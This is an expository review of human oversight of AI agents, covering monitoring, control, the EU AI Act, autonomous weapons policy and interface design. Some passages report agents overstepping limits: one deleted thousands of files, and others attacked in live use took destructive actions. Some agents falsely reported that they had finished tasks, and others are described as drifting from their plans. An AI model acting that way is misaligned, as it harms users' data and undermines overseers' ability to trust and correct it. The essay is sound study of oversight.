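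One paper lists five obstacles to supervising systems built on foundation models. The models process data too fast for a person to check. They do not reliably detect when a task is beyond their capabilities. Their behaviour varies, so a supervisor doesn't know what abnormal behaviour would look like. An interface that showed everything relevant would overwhelm the supervisor. Finally, people feel less in control, and less responsible, as the system takes over more of the work.

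Tsamados and colleagues call stepping in to correct a machine "negative control". They prefer "positive control", in which the person contributes throughout and roles can change as the work develops. Such a team has four requirements:

- The person and the agent share a picture of the task, their roles and each other's limits.
- Each informs the other when something changes.
- Each can commit to a course of action.
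- Over time they develop conventions for working together.

Commitments best help the manager anticipate what the agent will do. If the agent commits to archiving and never deleting, the manager knows what to expect, and any deletion is immediate evidence of a fault.

Teaming still requires the two kinds of knowledge, because its first requirement is that the partners understand and can predict each other. Tsamados and colleagues say this is probably the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet. One reason they gave in 2024 was that the models were poor at reasoning and planning. Models have since become much better at both, but their workings are still hard to interpret.

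The evidence for teaming is also thin. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, most of them laboratory simulations such as rescue games, and acknowledge that the field has studied performance more than control. They hope conventions will make an agent more predictable, but Lou and colleagues point out that the agent may change. Conventions seem most likely to help when the developer keeps the agent stable or announces changes. Even then, someone must be able to stop the agent when cooperation fails, so the manager would still need to supervise it.

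### What experienced developers do

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents at work. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. The researchers identified four forms of oversight.

| Form | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must not delete | They knew little about how the agent worked |
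| Planning with the agent | Revised its plan and split large tasks into small ones | They could not tell how much detail it needed |
| Monitoring during the work | Rarely did so, beyond glancing at logs or noticing that a run was taking too long | Redirecting an agent often failed, so they stopped it and started again |
| Review afterwards | Read the changed code and ran tests | They had not written the code, and every correction meant another review |

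The developers did much of their anticipating before the agent started, by imagining what might go wrong and blocking it, or by giving the agent a task too small for many surprises. Software developers can divide work into pieces and inspect each one before continuing, which is an advantage over pilots, who can't do this with a flight. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the small tasks explain why the developers monitored so little.

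They used shortcuts to review the agent's work. One was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it did. A participant said he looked at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. This works only if the agent keeps to the plan, and an agent may depart from its plan when it adapts to obstacles. Another shortcut was to accept code that passed its tests. The fruit fly result also passed its test, but relying on a pass is safe only if the tests cover everything that matters.

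Developers also skimmed the agent's output for anything odd, and tended to trust agents in areas they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, although both could make the same mistake. One developer avoided such shortcuts and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did.

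Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to check. That fairly describes why people use them, but the interviews did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, partly because confidentiality agreements discouraged people elsewhere from taking part. Most participants had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents can now work for much longer without help, so monitoring may no longer be as rare as it was in 2025. The researchers also asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the answers fall into these four forms.

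### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

People who review agents' work instead of doing their own may gradually lose the ability to review it. Mitchell and colleagues summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about fading manual skill to attention and critical judgement, because agents leave people fewer occasions to use them. As agents become more capable, their overseers practise less and have more to check.

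AI agents add a possible feedback loop, because developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate them. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simple plans over work that deserves approval. Later overseers would find it even harder to notice problems. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

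Most of their evidence about lost ability comes from tasks other than overseeing agents, such as colonoscopy (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) and essay writing (Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025).

| Setting | Finding | Weakness as evidence about overseeing agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | Developers use shortcuts and feel distant from code they did not write | Single interviews cannot show that anyone's ability declined |
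| AI agents | Some users complain online that supervising agents is dull | The accounts are few, and their authors chose to write them |
| Colonoscopy | After AI came into use, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before | The study was observational, and the AI helped with one visual task |
| Essay writing | People using a chatbot had weaker connectivity between brain regions | Brain activity is an indirect measure of the ability to judge someone else's work |
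| Older automation | People often lost awareness and recovered less well when the machine failed | The experiments were short and used fixed tasks |

The colonoscopy result is the most worrying because the doctors were already skilled and the outcome measured matters to patients. But it suggests that people lose skill when a machine helps them with a task, which is not quite the same as losing skill by overseeing the machine. A developer who reads every line of an agent's code might even learn from it. The danger seems greatest for people who approve work without examining it, and the interviews suggest that even experienced developers sometimes come close to this. It is plausible that overseeing agents erodes skill, but the evidence on agents does not yet show a decline or how fast one might happen.

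One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while the agent's plan is still developing. Their reply explains why adapting may be harder, but not why it would be impossible. They also argue that better explanations would not be enough, because a tired overseer may not read them carefully.

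Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI, which resembles Bainbridge's advice for plant operators. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, as airport security managers do by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. In an office, this would give the manager more errors to find than the agent's own, and records of which ones she caught would let her employer see when she had stopped looking. The researchers warn that employers could also use these records to judge staff. They have not tested the proposals on people who oversee agents.

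## Whether human control requires anticipation and understanding

Since people find it hard to anticipate and understand AI agents, it matters whether they have to do either in order to control them. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person controls a system only if she can intervene before it does irreversible harm.
2. She can intervene in time only if she anticipates what the system will do.
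3. She can choose the right intervention only if she understands the system.
4. Control therefore requires both anticipation and understanding, and a system that allows neither is not under human control.

The office manager has to stop the agent before it permanently deletes "Old scans" from the shared drive, so she has to anticipate the deletion. She also has to know what her intervention will do. For example, stopping the agent halfway through moving a folder might leave some files in the archive and others on the drive.

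The argument also assumes that control requires intervening well, not just being able to intervene. This is reasonable, because a person who presses buttons without knowing what they do is not making the system follow her decisions. The premises then support a stronger conclusion than the one stated, namely that a system is also outside human control if people can anticipate it but not understand it, or the reverse.

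### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act turns parts of this argument into legal duties. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

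| What overseers must be able to do | What they need for it |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance | System understanding and attention |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output | Knowledge of their own weaknesses |
| Interpret the output correctly | System understanding |
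| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Authority |
| Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state | A means of stopping it |

Article 14 requires overseers to understand mainly the system's capacities and limits, and they do not have to know its mechanism. The article also does not mention predicting the system's next action. But the duty to monitor presupposes some anticipation, because an overseer can recognise unexpected performance only if she expected something else.

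None of these duties applies yet. An amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were late.

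Regulators may also struggle to check whether a company complies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle requirements such as proper understanding. Article 14 would probably not help the office manager, because clearing a shared drive is not among the high-risk uses.

### Meaningful human control

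"Meaningful human control" began as a phrase in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by Article 36, a British campaign group. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

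A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. An agent that tracked the firm's legal duties would keep the contracts while the law required it and would treat them differently if the law changed.

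The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. This supports the premise that control requires understanding, but the person who understands may be a designer whom the overseer has never met. The designer's knowledge helps while the system is in use only if it reaches someone who can act on it, or if the designer has already used it to set the system's limits.

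The tracking condition fits the argument less well. A system that always responded to the right reasons would meet this condition even if nobody could stop it. People might be glad to have such a system, but they could not correct it if it misread a reason or if they changed their minds. It would behave well, but nobody would control it in the sense of having it follow their decisions.

Liu and Xu state the understanding premise most plainly. They hold that people can intervene effectively only when they understand how an AI system makes its decisions. They offer little argument for this premise, although medicine provides apparent counterexamples.

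### Policy on autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross largely accepts that human control requires anticipation and understanding. Its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, was less strict. It required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and to give trained operators an understandable interface and clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off.

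The laws of war already presuppose some anticipation. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks that can be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander can't make this comparison without some idea of what the weapon will hit. She has to foresee the likely consequences of the attack, though not each of the weapon's movements.

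No treaty yet sets specific rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate some. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts a large majority in favour, but the conference works by consensus and did not agree to negotiate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

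*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding. States have not yet agreed how much an operator must be able to predict or understand.

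### When correcting mistakes afterwards is enough

An overseer does not always have to act before the system does. Sterz and colleagues count reversing a faulty decision as a form of oversight, and a manager who can restore any file the agent removes may not need to foresee the removal. This is consistent with the premise about irreversible harm, because a deletion she can undo is not yet irreversible, so "before irreversible harm" can be long after the action.

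A simple inequality shows when reacting is enough. Let w be the time between the first visible sign of an action and the moment its harm becomes permanent. The overseer can rely on reacting if:

time to notice + time to decide + time for the intervention to work < w

If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, w is about 30 days. If the agent erases them permanently, w is close to zero for each file. The coding agent that reportedly deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds was removing about 468 a second, so a person who took 30 seconds to stop it would have lost about 14,000 files. Designers can often make w longer, for example by delaying permanent deletion. They can also remove the need to react by denying the agent permission to delete anything.

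But a long recovery period helps only if somebody notices the loss before it ends. Nobody has opened "Old scans" for four years, so nobody is likely to miss it within 30 days. If the auditors ask for the contracts in the sixth week, the files will be gone, even though anyone could have restored them during the first month. Some actions also have effects that no backup can reverse. For example, if the agent sends a contract to the wrong address and a competitor reads it, the manager can't undo the disclosure.

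The manager also can't rely on the agent to tell her what needs correcting. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which Natalie Shapira and colleagues attacked AI agents in live use to expose their weaknesses. Some agents took destructive actions, and some reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. Late correction requires someone who knows which actions can be reversed and for how long, and how to check the drive itself. This is mostly knowledge of the storage system, which is much easier to get than knowledge of the agent.

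### Noticing trouble instead of predicting it

Perhaps an overseer only has to recognise the system's mistakes. Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker argued in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2025) that reliably detecting errors, including unfair outputs, is crucial to effective oversight. They drew on signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's sensitivity (how well she can tell errors from correct outputs) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error when she is unsure).

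A lack of sensitivity and a response bias need different remedies. A manager who can't tell a valuable scan from a worthless one lacks sensitivity and needs better information. One who suspects that a scan is valuable but lets the agent carry on has a response bias, which clearer instructions or less time pressure might correct.

Response bias also explains why an overseer does not need confident predictions. Suppose a pause costs $10 of working time and losing the contracts would cost $50,000. If a pause would prevent the loss, it is worth making whenever the chance of loss is above 1 in 5,000 ($10 ÷ $50,000), so a slight suspicion is enough. But pausing before every one of several thousand actions would cost the manager as much as she hopes to save, so she still needs some way to tell which actions are riskier.

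Detection works best when there is a delay between an output and its effect. A recruiter can examine a system's rejection of an applicant before sending the letter, without having to predict the system's next decision. She still has to anticipate how the letter would affect the applicant. When an agent acts immediately, the first sign of an error may be the harm itself. Unfairness can also be impossible to see in any single output, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that an overseer must choose a standard of fairness before she can detect a breach of it.

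The detection view therefore shows that timely intervention does not always require predicting the system's next action, because detection is enough when a person can recognise the error and still has time to correct it. Langer and Baum do not rely on detection alone, since they also wrote the 2026 paper on anticipatory oversight with two others.

### Setting the rules in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that the person who delegates a task should write down the conditions under which the agent works, which they call a normative agenda. It has four kinds of content. For the shared drive, they might be:

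- **Purposes:** free a fifth of the drive, but put keeping records ahead of saving space.
- **Boundaries:** archive files, delete nothing, and leave the accounts folder alone.
- **Considerations:** the firm has legal duties to keep some documents, even old ones.
- **Escalation conditions:** stop and ask about any folder of scans that the agent cannot read.

The considerations are meant for cases that the boundaries do not settle. For example, if the agent finds a folder of old tax letters that no rule mentions, the note about legal duties gives it a reason to keep them.

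The researchers think that watching individual actions is not enough, and they illustrate this with the secretary agent, whose owner leads a research group. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full calendar. Most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to ask at short notice, so the agent has gradually cut them off from supervision. In another example, it forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents, one at a time. Each message seems reasonable, but together they spread confidential work much more widely than the owner would accept.

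The owner could predict each of these actions correctly and still miss the pattern. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distal reasons, which are broader plans and commitments. A full calendar is a proximal reason to decline a meeting, and the owner's duty to supervise her students is a distal reason to make room for it. The agent can respond well to proximal reasons and ignore distal ones. Under their proposal, the owner reads the record of the agent's work, notices what she failed to write down, and revises the agenda for the next round.

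This method leaves the owner less to anticipate, since she no longer needs to foresee each reply. But she has to do it earlier, foreseeing kinds of harm well enough to write rules against them. Otherwise she discovers the gap in the rules only when she reads the record. She can make up the week of supervision the students have lost by then, but she can't take back the manuscripts. Revising the rules after each round is therefore a good way to deal with harms only if people can repair them.

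Some escalation conditions rely on the system recognising when it is unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe a statistical method called conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system goes ahead if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In some tasks, this made decisions more accurate. But the 95% is an average over cases like those engineers used to set up the method. When the firm starts receiving a new type of document, the agent may be wrong much more often and still not ask for help.

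Baum and colleagues consider the objection that their method creates an illusion of control, since written rules, logs and regular reviews look like control whether or not anyone takes them seriously. They reply that three features of their account help to show when control is only a pretence. The agenda has to give reasons, unlike a box-ticking checklist. The reviewer has to compare the agent's whole course of action with those reasons. The owner has to answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong, so the people affected can demand an explanation from her. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame.

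They rightly admit that none of this prevents the illusion. If the agent harms a student, strict answerability gives the student someone to question, but it gives the owner no extra power over the agent. Whether she controls it depends on whether it follows her rules, and she needs some understanding of the system to judge that. Baum and colleagues say that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and current technology can't support it, organisations should delay using them. This comes close to accepting the original conclusion, since they would keep a system out of use if people could neither supervise its actions nor effectively limit them.

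### Predicting the result but not the moves

A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but she can predict that the grandmaster will beat her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used Garry Kasparov to make this point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). If the weak player could always predict Kasparov's next move, she could play as well as he does by making that move herself. So an overseer can't foresee everything a system will do at a task it performs better than she does, and requiring her to do so would rule out any such system.

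The result can be highly predictable all the same. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict a player's average score against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above her opponent should score about 0.91 per game, and one rated 800 points above should score about 0.99. The formula does not predict which moves either player will make.

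Someone who hires a grandmaster to win a game doesn't have to foresee the moves, because the rules of chess limit what a move can do and the person hiring cares only about the result. Neither condition holds when a manager has an AI agent free up space on a shared drive. She may be able to confidently predict that the agent will free a fifth of the space, but it can do that by archiving holiday photographs or by erasing the contracts, which is the harm she wants to prevent.

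Predicting the result is also of little use if the result is unwanted. A weak chess player who correctly expects to lose still has no control over the game. The chess argument shows that control cannot require foreseeing every action of a more capable system, but an overseer may still need to foresee the system's side effects unless something limits them as firmly as the rules limit a chess piece.

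### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against preferring explainable AI systems to more accurate ones, using aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors began prescribing aspirin in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieves pain until John Vane's work in 1971. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades, and researchers are still unsure why. Where people know little about underlying causes, London argues, they should rely on careful tests of whether a system works, and use it only for the tasks on which they have tested it.

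An apparent understanding of the mechanism can even mislead. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often preceded sudden death, and that encainide and flecainide suppressed them, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Debra Echt and colleagues, 1991) reports a randomised trial in which 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Doctors would have made better decisions by relying on the trial than by relying on the explanation.

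London's argument shows that an overseer can often choose well without knowing a system's mechanism, but she still needs to know what the tests covered, which is a form of system understanding. Engineers of automated cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest extending the idea to AI systems in general. A person who relies on tested performance has to notice when the system leaves this domain.

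That can be difficult without some grasp of how the system reaches its answers. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home.

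The most accurate model for predicting deaths from pneumonia was a neural network, whose reasoning nobody could read. The researchers decided not to use it on patients because a rule-based model had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, and the neural network might have learned the same rule or others like it. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since the rule fitted those records. Asthma patients had died less often because they received more intensive care, and using a model with this rule to decide treatment would have changed that care. People saw this only because they could read the rule-based model and knew how hospitals treated asthma.

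London could reply that predicting old records correctly was the wrong test, and that the model needed a trial, as a drug does. A trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice might have revealed the danger. This is a good reply where such a trial is possible, but harder to apply to AI agents. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, whereas agents keep changing, and their tasks are too varied for any trial to include them all.

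Tests are also weak evidence about rare disasters. If an agent completes n independent test runs without a single disaster, the highest failure rate that fits this result at the usual 95% confidence level is roughly:

3 ÷ n

An agent that completes 300 test runs without destroying anything important could still do so in one run out of 100. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs under realistic conditions. People can therefore rely on testing instead of understanding how the system works when the task is stable and moderate errors are tolerable. When conditions change or a single failure would be disastrous, they need another reason to expect the results to hold, such as knowing why the system works or that a separate barrier would contain a failure.

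An overseer who can always press a stop button may still need to understand the system to stop it safely. Article 14 specifies a halt "in a safe state", which matters because a surgical robot that stops in the middle of a cut may be more dangerous than one that finishes it. The overseer can intervene correctly without knowing what the system is doing only if a designer has made sure that stopping is always safe, and then she is relying on the designer's understanding.

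### Institutions and automated checks

Even if control requires a lot of knowledge, a single overseer may not need to have it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green studied 41 policies on government algorithms and found that they generally relied on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggested that people could not do this reliably. Such policies could also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials could point to the person in charge.

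Green proposed shifting the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human oversight it planned would work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The original argument may be right that an overseer needs to understand a system, but legally requiring her to understand it does not make her able to.

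An institution can control whether people use a system, and for what, without anticipating the system's individual actions. To do so, its officials need to know how often the system fails, whom the failures harm, and whether overseers catch them. But institutions are slow. An agency that reviews its error figures every six months can withdraw a bad benefits algorithm, but too late for a family that has already lost its home. To control individual decisions, the agency needs safeguards that work faster than its reviews.

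One such safeguard requires more than one person to agree. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each person misses one false match in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But if the photograph is misleading, both may make the same mistake, and the second check adds much less.

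Software can also check an agent's actions faster than any person. A program on the shared drive could block every deletion unless another copy of the file existed. It would save "Old scans" even if no one anticipated the deletion or knew that the folder contained contracts. But the engineer who wrote it would have to understand what counts as a copy. If the program counted a shortcut to the original file as a copy, it would allow the agent to delete the only real one.

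People therefore need to understand the check and what it can miss, and need to know much less about the agent. This helps more when the check is a short program that an engineer can test thoroughly than when it is another AI model, which might share the agent's blind spots and whose limits someone would also need to understand. Someone must also find out if the check stops working, as Bainbridge said of automatic alarms.

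### How much people need to know

The original argument is too strong because it requires one overseer to anticipate and understand every action. The objections still allow a weaker claim, which is that for every serious harm a system could cause, someone with the power to prevent or reverse it must know enough to do so before it becomes permanent. What that person needs to know depends on whether people can undo the action, how much time they have, and how closely the conditions resemble those in which the system has proved reliable.

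| Kind of action | What someone must anticipate | What someone must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible and easy to notice, such as moving a folder that staff use daily | Very little | How to undo it, and for how long that is possible |
| Reversible but easy to miss, such as putting an unused folder in the recycle bin | Which kinds of file are at risk, so that they know what to check | Where the agent tends to make mistakes |
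| Irreversible but slow to take effect, such as a deletion scheduled for tomorrow | The particular action and its consequences | How to cancel it safely |
| Irreversible and immediate, such as erasing files or sending an email | The kind of harm, before the agent starts | Which limits or checks would prevent it, and whether the agent could get around them |
| Irreversible, in conditions unlike any tested | How the new conditions could lead to harm | Enough about how the agent works to judge whether past results still hold, or how to contain a failure |

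Liu and Xu also match human authority to risk. They would let AI handle routine tasks alone, require supervision for moderately risky ones, and leave the final decision to people in the most dangerous cases. This is sensible, but the seriousness of a harm does not determine what an overseer needs to know. Erasing the contracts tonight and scheduling their erasure for next week would do the same damage. The overseer can stop the scheduled erasure if she reads the schedule in time, but to stop the immediate one she needs a rule or a barrier already in place.

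On this view, a person can control some of a system's actions and not others. The office manager may have full control over how the agent archives files and none over what it sends by email. To protect "Old scans", she has to know before the agent starts that it may misjudge scanned documents and that its deletions are permanent, and then either take away its permission to delete or have someone check the scans first. She does not have to know how its neural network represents a contract, or which folder it will open next. If nobody could know about the risk to the scans, and nothing else kept the agent from deleting them, the contracts would survive only by luck.

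## Designing interfaces that show plans, reasons and limits

An agent clearing a shared drive produces thousands of facts, but the office manager needs only a few of them to save "Old scans". If the screen showed her everything, she could miss the scans as easily as if it showed her nothing. Designers therefore have to find out which facts an overseer needs, and when, before they decide how to display them.

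### Working out what the overseer needs to know

Endsley's method for this is goal-directed task analysis, which she and Debra Jones explain in *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2012). Designers interview people who do the job well about their goals, because the steps of a job change with the equipment but its goals mostly stay the same. They divide each main goal into subgoals, write the decisions each subgoal involves as questions, and list the information each decision requires at Endsley's three levels. The experts say what they would ideally want to know, even if no existing display provides it, and other experts check the result for gaps.

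On the shared drive, the main goal might be to free a fifth of the space without losing anything the firm needs.

| Subgoal | Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the records the firm must hold | Should the agent go ahead with this folder? | Its name, its file types and the planned action | Whether the agent could read the files, and whether the law protects them | When the agent will reach it, and whether the loss would be permanent |
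| Free enough space | Should the agent continue? | Space freed so far | Distance from the target | Whether the archive will fill up first, and what the agent will do then |
| Recover from mistakes | Should anyone restore a file now? | Which files have moved or gone | Whether another copy exists | When the chance to restore them ends |

An ordinary file browser mostly shows what is in the perception column. The manager would have to work out herself whether the archive will fill up before the agent reaches its target. Endsley and Jones advise designers to display such conclusions directly and to group information by goal instead of by the device it comes from.

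The method suits jobs whose goals stay the same. An air traffic controller's goals change little between shifts, but the manager may ask one agent to clear a drive today and book flights tomorrow. Designers can't interview experts about every possible request. Designers can still analyse decisions that recur in most tasks, such as whether to let the agent continue and whether to undo its work.

### What overseers asked for

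Overseers can also help design the interfaces they use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work, six in computer science and six in psychology. Groups of three met twice for two hours. At the first meeting, participants had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had marked 82 answers, and then discussed what would have helped them. At the second, they built a paper model of their ideal interface.

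Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the system's. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they found this inefficient and often frustrating. On reflection, they preferred to concentrate on cases where a mistake was likely or would matter, such as unusual answers and students just below the pass mark. One participant who set out to stop students failing because of the system's errors had a better experience than the rest.

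The researchers identified four needs. Overseers wanted to understand their own role, to understand the AI system, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues or the system. The researchers combined these needs with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve considerations for designers, including varied work, feedback on the effect of an intervention, and a manageable load.

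The findings about roles are the most useful for AI agents. Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting individual answers, and one also separated finding errors from fixing them, so that the interface would not draw people back into marking. A permission prompt for every file could likewise leave the manager sorting the drive herself. But she still needs a button to accept or reject permanent deletions, because she may have no later chance to save a file, whereas a teacher can correct a mark next week.

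One participant wanted to start with the answers the system was least confident about. This works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The groups did not test their paper interfaces, so the workshops are better evidence of what overseers want than of what helps them find errors.

### Three frameworks for deciding what to show

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory applied Endsley's three levels to the agent in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Their model calls for the interface to show the agent's current action and plan, its reasons, and the outcome it expects, including its uncertainty. Before the agent reached "Old scans", the manager would see that it planned to delete the folder, had classed it as useless because nobody had opened it for four years, and expected to free 40 gigabytes with little chance of anyone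 missing the files. She could then notice that the reason leaves out the firm's legal duties.

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson and colleagues start from how people and machines depend on each other. They break a task into the abilities it requires and ask who can do each part alone and who could help. The answers determine three properties of the interface. Observability means each partner can see what matters about the other's state and work. Predictability means each can count on the other's actions when planning their own. Directability means each can influence what the other does.

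On the shared drive, the agent can sort ordinary documents alone but needs help with scans it cannot read. The interface should therefore list those scans (observability), the agent should always stop before acting on them (predictability), and the manager should be able to answer "keep", "archive" or "delete" (directability). Under Chen's model, she might get an excellent description of the coming deletion but no way to change it, whereas coactive design includes that ability in the analysis. The National Academies report lists Johnson's techniques among several promising ways to plan how people and AI share work.

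Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed for power plants and similar systems, shows the limits within which the work must stay. It aims to help operators with events that no designer foresaw. In a water tank, for example:

change in volume = water flowing in − water flowing out

If a display shows water flowing in and out at the same rate while the water level falls, the operator can see that water is escaping, even if nobody thought to install a leak alarm. Designers find such relationships by describing the plant at five levels, from its purposes and the physical laws that govern it down to the condition of its equipment.

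The shared drive has a similar relationship. If nobody else adds or removes files, then:

files at the start = files still in place + files in the archive + files deleted

If the drive held 10,000 files and the storage system now lists 8,200 in place and 1,700 in the archive, the agent has deleted 100 files, regardless of what it reported.

In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) proposes using this approach for AI agents. The user would see a live map connecting the purpose of the task to the agent's reasoning, its tools and the commands it runs, instead of a bar that reads "Processing". At checkpoints, the agent would present its interpretation of the goal for approval. Simões-Marques does not test the proposal. Water in the tank always follows the physical law shown on the display, but an agent's account of its purpose may be wrong, so the parts of the map that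 come from the storage system deserve more confidence than those that come from the agent.

### Experiments on transparency displays

Joseph Mercado, Chen and colleagues tested Chen's model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of the eight missions, its first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Every participant used three displays. The simplest showed the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also included projected outcomes and uncertainty.

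Participants made better choices and trusted the agent more as the display showed more information. They took no longer, and neither their reported workload nor an objective measure of it increased. This is good evidence that reasons and projections can help people reject a bad plan. But the conditions were favourable, because participants had only two plans to compare, they had information that exposed the agent's mistakes, and the agent was wrong often enough to keep them alert. The office manager would have a similar advantage only if she remembered the contracts.

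Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on agent transparency in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022). They found that transparency tended to improve awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the extra information about the agent into the main display.

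Research on AI advice is less encouraging. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations made no significant difference. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis's meta-analysis of 90 studies, *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), found a moderate link between explanation and trust, though greater trust is an improvement only when the system is trustworthy.

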